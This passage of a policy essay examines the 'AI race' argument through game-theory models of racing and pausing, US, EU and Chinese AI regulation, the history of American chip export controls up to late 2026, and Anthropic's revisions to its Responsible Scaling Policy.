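Each country now prefers to keep the rule if the other does, but still prefers to drop it if the other drops it, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will keep the rule with probability p, A should keep its own when 3p is greater than 2.5p + 2(1 − p), which is true when p is above 80%. If an all-out race is worth 1 to each country instead of the 2 in the table, the threshold falls to about 67%.

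The payoff for racing alone may be lower than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, so a lead may not last long enough to bring dominance. They lower the payoff from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That slightly overstates the result, because at 3 racing alone only ties with mutual restraint, and a country still never does worse by racing. The payoff has to fall below 3 before restraint is the better choice when the rival also holds back.

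In two models from 2026, whether rivals race depends on how bad a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. When the harm from losing control is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When the harm is higher, a mutual pause can also be stable if the states trust each other, and when it is very high, both prefer to pause. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) finds a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms, which race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between.

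*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players may race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second leaves little value in waiting. The disagreement matters most when a country believes its rival will race regardless, since it then expects its own restraint to prevent little harm, however large the disaster would be.

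### What verification changes

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping the rule. It gives each country more confidence in the other and makes secret violations less rewarding.

In the first table, suppose B will drop its rule only if it catches A dropping its own. Let q be the chance that B finds out before A has gained anything from its lead. A's expected payoff from dropping the rule is 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q. This is less than the 3 it gets from keeping the rule when q is above 50%. Inspection could therefore deter countries in a prisoner's dilemma from dropping their rules, even if it missed many violations.

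Detection also has to be fast. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) studies two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology. If a firm learns quickly that its rival has stopped, neither races forever, but if it learns slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. But fast detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities until they release a product. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both models may also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments could more easily trust each other to follow a rule on public releases than one on training inside a data centre.

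### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an influential early model of an AI race, in which teams can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. It has these parts:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
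- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner builds a safe AI with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

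s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, teams choose full safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

More teams raise the risk here because a team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins. With more rivals, it is less likely to win, so the harm it expects from cutting safety falls while the gain stays the same. The values in the table come from the model's formulas with µ = 1.5 and e = 1.

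| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% |
| Only their own | 50% | 62.5% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 63% |

Information raises the risk because teams can see when cutting safety would help them. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking fewer precautions. When every capability is public, the strongest team wins, but it has to cut safety enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. With e = 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 1 or more means none.

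There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Less hostility always reduces the risk. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5 in the example and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk disappears for both two and three teams.

The model's result about information is about teams learning how capable their rivals are. Inspectors would check whether a rival is following a safety rule, so the result isn't in itself an argument against verification. In practice, an inspection might also reveal the rival's capabilities, and negotiators would have to design it carefully.

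Later work has questioned several of the model's assumptions. *Racing to Ruin* points out that teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't watch and respond to each other. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and finds that public information is then less dangerous than private information, except in races where a small lead almost settles the result. This is because states that discover a large gap compete less, which usually outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. The warning about information therefore applies to a fairly narrow kind of race.

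Another criticism is that the 2013 model assumes a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which is hard to believe if the disaster is human extinction. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption, which is partly why a mutual pause can be stable in their model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the 2013 model also assumes a disaster affects every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead lets the risk fall only on developers that ignore safety procedures, and makes the outcome depend on how soon someone could achieve supremacy. Finally, the 2013 model has no government that could impose a rule on every team, so it explains why teams might want to abandon precautions but not whether a law would stop them.

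### The argument in American politics

After Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance said there that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and objected to European rules on American technology companies. The United States and Britain refused to sign the nonbinding closing declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, supported.

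The Trump administration made the argument official policy on 23 July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. In the plan, the administration told agencies to look for regulations that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend discretionary AI funds. It returned to the funding idea that December in its order against state AI laws. But in the plan it also called for stronger enforcement of export controls on AI chips, security tests of frontier models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. People who want their country to win the AI race can support restrictions that hold back its rival or protect its lead.

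Trump used the argument in May 2026 when he postponed his order on model testing. By November, after the midterm elections, his position had softened. He still told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. But The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he also said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulations did not put the country in "a deep second position". On that view, whether a rule is acceptable depends mainly on how much delay it causes.

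### Europe's version

European politicians worry more about lost growth than about military dominance, and they compare Europe with the United States as well as China. The most influential statement of this concern is *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a September 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that this burden hampered innovation.

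In January 2025 the Commission responded with a programme called the Competitiveness Compass, which promised to cut companies' reporting burdens by at least a quarter. In September Draghi said the EU should pause the AI Act's high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. The Commission proposed a delay two months later in the Digital Omnibus. Draghi's speech probably contributed to this decision, but industry had already asked for a delay and the technical standards were late.

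Draghi himself blamed regulation only in part. He also pointed to a fragmented market, expensive energy and low investment, which he wanted to raise by €750 billion to €800 billion a year. The legal scholar Anu Bradford goes further in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), attributing Europe's weakness in technology mainly to its divided market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. If she is right, weaker AI rules would do little to help Europe catch up.

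### How long the lead is and what a rule costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a website where users compare chatbots' answers fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Neither measure covers models that companies keep to themselves, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

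A rule that made every American model come out 30 days later would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. The loss would not grow with each new model if developers kept working on the next one while officials tested the last. A six-month halt to training would use up most of the lead if China did not stop too. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a unilateral pause than against a safety report or a short test.

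There is little direct evidence on how much safety rules slow frontier developers. The best studies concern the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared because of the law, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This shows that a digital rule can damage innovation. But the GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles Europeans' data, including tiny app makers, while the main duties in the state frontier laws fall only on large developers, for whom a safety plan costs relatively little.

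Rules can also delay a product's release without slowing its development. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, long after its American launch, mainly because of a dispute over personal data. Meta could still improve the model in the meantime.

Whether the lead outweighs the harm depends partly on how well a country can protect its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model, so a faster American programme could also speed up China's. Supporters of racing reply that AI may soon accelerate its own development so much that even a short lead becomes decisive. They also argue that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid development would make the leader more likely to lose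 control of its own systems, and with them its advantage. Nobody has good evidence on how likely a decisive lead or a loss of control is, so confident claims that the lead matters more are premature.

### China's own rules

China regulated generative AI before the United States or the EU did, although Trump told CBS that China has no guardrails. He had said in September that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and on synthetic media since January 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. Providers have also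 had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

These rules only partly support the idea that China would match American safety law. They deal mainly with political content, fraud and social stability, and the 2023 measures exempt models that are not offered to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model for internal use without breaking them. Unlike American federal law, China's rules do restrict developers, sometimes before a product's release, but they don't closely resemble the rules American safety advocates want.

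It is also uncertain whether China is racing towards AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for that claim in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence on its investment. That evidence may be out of date. A mistaken belief about a rival can still have large effects. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the development of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

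A country's behaviour also affects its rival's. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which, if two countries are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. American politicians who assume that China will race whatever the United States does may make a race more likely.

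### The dialogue with China

In late September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China described the talks as a dialogue on "risks and benefits", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

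None of these announced commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or provides for inspections. They show that China is willing to discuss shared dangers, which is weaker evidence than a matching rule would be. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thought September's results might be near the most the relationship would allow. He said China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

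The incident channel is also a reason to regulate at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already has such a requirement, but Congress has not passed one. Until it does, the US government could promise to warn China about an accident that the company responsible has no federal duty to disclose.

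American policy also makes it harder to find out whether China would match a broader rule. At the Shenzhen summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing may support global rules partly because they would restrain whichever country is ahead. The only way to find out whether it is sincere is to propose a specific limit that both sides could check.

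### When other countries adopt the rule

People who make the race argument assume that a strict rule drives business to countries with weaker ones. The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter standards for car emissions than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they didn't want to lose such a large market. Other states then adopted similar standards. Vogel called this the California effect. Companies that already comply with a strict rule have a reason to want it applied to their competitors. That may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's bill, which resembled laws they already had to obey.

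Bradford applied the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argued that a jurisdiction's rules spread when it has a large market, competent regulators and a preference for strict standards. The rules must also govern something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and it must be cheaper for companies to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions. Foreign governments may later copy the law, sometimes because their own exporters ask for it.

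The AI Act imposes the same duties on any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it does not put European companies at a disadvantage to American or Chinese ones in that market. European companies may still be at a disadvantage abroad if foreign competitors can sell a cheaper, less restricted version there.

AI only partly meets Bradford's last condition. Training a separate model for each market is expensive, but a company can withhold a product from one market at little cost. In July 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable regulation for its decision not to release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. Market access also gives a government little influence over systems that nobody sells. The AI Act excludes military uses, and a foreign army or laboratory that keeps a model for itself has no reason to comply. The spread of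 rules across borders therefore answers the race argument best for commercial products, and hardly addresses the military competition that the argument's supporters fear most.

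## Export controls on AI chips

The race argument is usually made against restrictive AI rules, but it is the main reason for the American limits on selling AI chips to China. The Commerce Department office that runs export controls justified the first limits by citing China's possible use of advanced computing for weapons, military modernisation and human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

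Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its smaller competitor AMD account for most of the sales lost to export controls. The benefit, if there is one, is spread over the whole country. In Wilson's scheme this is entrepreneurial politics, and the entrepreneurs are members of Congress who distrust China. For most of 2025 and 2026, though, the companies did not need to defeat those members in a vote, because the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen chip controls by itself. The department answers to the president, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could see the president in person.

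### Thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered chips that exceeded a limit on processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. For most sales to China, officials applied a "presumption of denial", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), which meant that a licence applicant could expect a refusal unless it gave them a strong reason to agree.

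The controls applied only to chips that met both a processing-power threshold and a data-transfer threshold, so Nvidia could avoid them by keeping a chip below one. It slowed the data transfer of its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800.

In October 2023 the bureau replaced the transfer test with total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800. The bureau also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from selling many small chips in place of one big one. According to Export Compliance Daily,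 a lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. That put it just outside both parts of the lower band, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it better at running trained models than expected from its TPP. In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China to delay the country's advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs, but the H20 remained legal to sell there.

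### A worldwide rule that never applied

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries would each have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and approved companies could have bought more. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable unpublished models.

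Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months it was set aside only by a press announcement.

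The promised replacement also took 18 months. During that time, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The trade began before 2025, so dropping the diffusion rule didn't create it, but the rule might have limited it.

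### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration went further than Biden's and required a licence for the H20. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory it could not sell elsewhere, according to Observer's *Trump Reverses China Chip Ban After Jensen Huang’s Quiet Diplomacy* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* reports that AMD estimated its own possible loss at around $800 million. Three months later Huang met President Trump, and within days officials had assured both companies that they would get licences.

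That sequence suggests that Huang changed the policy, but the United States was also negotiating with China over rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Mint's *Nvidia’s Huang Wins China Reprieve in Rare Trade War Reversal* concluded that it was unclear how much the lobbying had mattered. The trade talks may have given the United States an occasion to change the policy, which it could then justify with Huang's arguments.

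In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 statute behind the controls forbids charging for licence applications. It also raised little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review and added security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) recounts a report that Nvidia's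 general counsel told the officials writing the terms that Trump "wants this to go fast".

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has drawn attention to the $25 million that Nvidia reportedly gave towards the White House ballroom months before the H200 decision (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). The timing alone doesn't show that the gift had any effect. The government's share of revenue is a more visible problem, because the government now earns more when its officials approve more licences.

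### How officials loosen a rule without a vote

Congress gave the Commerce Department broad powers over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials can use these powers in at least five ways, each of which can either tighten or loosen controls.

| What officials decide | Example of loosening | Example of tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips need a licence | None among the main episodes | H20, April 2025 |
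| Which countries and uses need one | Diffusion rule not enforced, May 2025 | Rented computing and five more countries, November 2026 |
| How to review applications | Case-by-case review for the H200, January 2026 | Presumption of denial for advanced chips, October 2022 |
| Whether to grant a particular licence | 21 approvals by May 2026 | One rejection in the same period |
| Which companies to blacklist | No additions for 13 months from October 2025 | Megaspeed and six others, November 2026 |

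The 2018 act exempts export controls from the comment process and court review that slow the repeal of most regulations. The bureau can put a rule into effect the day it publishes it and ask for comments afterwards.

Licence decisions are even easier to change, and they are normally confidential. Officials can approve one sale after another without changing the published rule, and outsiders cannot count the approvals. The act does let a congressional committee publish licence information if it finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

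### What the licensing records revealed

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legislative authority to publish AI chip license information on 19 November 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000. The approvals, issued from December 2025 to May 2026, covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

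According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), officials approved 21 of 54 applications, returned nine without a decision, rejected one and were still reviewing 23. A presumption of denial would be expected to produce many more rejections. But the approved chips made up only about a quarter of those requested, and the largest requests, including one for 610,000 chips for Alibaba, were not approved.

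Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were to receive 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says are linked to China's military. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that the Pentagon added three of the four only after the approvals. Mast also alleges that two companies named in Nvidia's applications are fronts for smuggling. Nvidia responded to the release by saying that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

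None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia later stopped the shipments. The slow start was partly because China at first blocked the imports, and Chinese restrictions limited the approved buyers more than American ones did. The approvals therefore probably did little to increase China's computing power, but they show how far the American rule had weakened. In about five months, officials approved more than 17 times as many chips for China as the diffusion rule's basic allowance would have given a middle-tier country over more than two years.

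### The rules of November 2026

The policy changed direction after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the spying claims groundless, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told Congress he never believed she was a spy. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed its directors.

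On 16 November the bureau released a rule on renting chips abroad. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, as the bureau acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The reports about Megaspeed may explain the rule's date but probably not much of its content, since the rule runs to 132 pages and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as long-awaited.

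A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 slightly weaker chips. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

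Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier counts as knowing about a prohibited use if a data centre will not provide information about its customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, except those to companies with US headquarters. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Commerce Department exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

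This rule depends on discretion too. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the bureau will review applications case by case, which is how it approved the H200 sales.

On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American goods and are usually refused one. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls the listing erroneous. The department had asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and ten days after Bessent complained on television that the listing had not happened.

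Reluctance to upset Beijing may explain some of the delay. HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* cites a Reuters finding that the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, which officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with China. The H20 restrictions had also been a bargaining tool. A rule meant to weaken a rival is useful in negotiations with that rival, and each negotiation is a chance to relax it.

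### The defence bill

Legislators who want the controls to last have tried to write them into law through the annual defence bill, but they failed in 2025. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, and negotiators left the act out of the bill. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

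Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, and in July 2026 he got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported the same month that legislators were adding three export measures to the bill. In September Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften them, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). The proposals were therefore ready, and already in a must-pass bill, months before the Megaspeed reports made them popular, which fits the pattern Kingdon described.

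By 4 December all three measures had cleared negotiations between the House and the Senate. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. Eastland's sources, describing private talks, expected the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending in the same bill (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

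The three measures would do the following:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against renting advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment and would let the United States impose controls on foreign companies if negotiations failed.

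The AI OVERWATCH Act is weaker than the debate around it suggests. Lau and colleagues described a version that would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, so the 18-month limit looks like a late concession. The ban would mainly stop Trump from changing his mind about Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200 and which he has repeatedly said China should not have. It would leave the H200 policy unchanged. If the ban became law in December and was not extended, it could end in mid-2028, before the next president takes office. The Business Times described a broader power for Congress to block licences, much as it can block arms sales. If the final text includes that power, it would do more than the temporary ban to make the restrictions last.

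Negotiators also softened the Match Act. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The revised version would let them do so with American permission.

Nvidia also had less reason to fight than in 2025. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the quarter that ended in October. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became hard to sustain on 30 November, when Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. Republican leaders also had an incentive to act before January, when Democrats will control both chambers and could write stricter terms. The Megaspeed reports probably mattered most, but all these changes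 came within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects.

### Dependence or scarcity

Huang argues for selling chips to China because he thinks controls give Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market in which to grow and improve. He also argues that Chinese developers will stay dependent on American technology if they build on American chips. He told an interviewer that he wanted "the American tech stack to be the global standard", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same argument.

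There is some evidence that export controls push Chinese buyers toward domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and by that summer many Chinese buyers had moved to local suppliers. But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, and in 2025 and 2026 its officials discouraged or blocked purchases that Washington had allowed. If Beijing is determined to end its dependence on American chips, continued sales may not prevent it. Huang argued that China's armed forces would not rely on Nvidia chips because Washington could cut off the supply, and Chinese companies can reason the same way.

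Supporters of controls answer that computing power is the scarce input. Knowledge of how to train models spreads quickly through papers and staff, while only a few companies can make the best chips. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The bureau approved more than four times that number of H200s and MI325Xs combined. Chinese companies also sought 3.4 million chips and rented others abroad, which suggests that chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

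The best evidence against the controls is that Chinese models are still only months behind American ones after four years of controls. But this isn't a clean test, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which could legally be exported to China until October 2023, and other developers had rented or diverted chips. According to Meeks, Huang accepted in his testimony on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If the controls had kept all these chips out of China, the gap might have been larger, or Chinese engineers might have found ways around the shortage sooner.

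For the next few years, the evidence favours supporters of controls, because Huawei could not quickly replace the chips that Chinese companies want. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade, though it depends on how fast China learns to make advanced chips without foreign equipment. The Match Act may therefore matter more in the long run than the two measures aimed at Nvidia, even though it would not restrict Nvidia's sales.

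## Competition between AI companies

Companies make the race argument about each other as well as about China. A developer that limits itself may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't, which puts pressure on companies to loosen the rules they write for themselves. Competition also influences which laws a company supports, because a law can bind its rivals too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

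Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous their capabilities were and required stronger protection against theft and misuse at each higher level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause (Anthropic, 2023).

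Under its policy, Anthropic would ignore the danger from other companies' models when classifying its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the company as "unilaterally adopting" the policy.

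The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required a pause in training if security was inadequate. But a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

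Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A duty to delay remains in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

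- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

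Neither duty applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. That may be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. The policy itself added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

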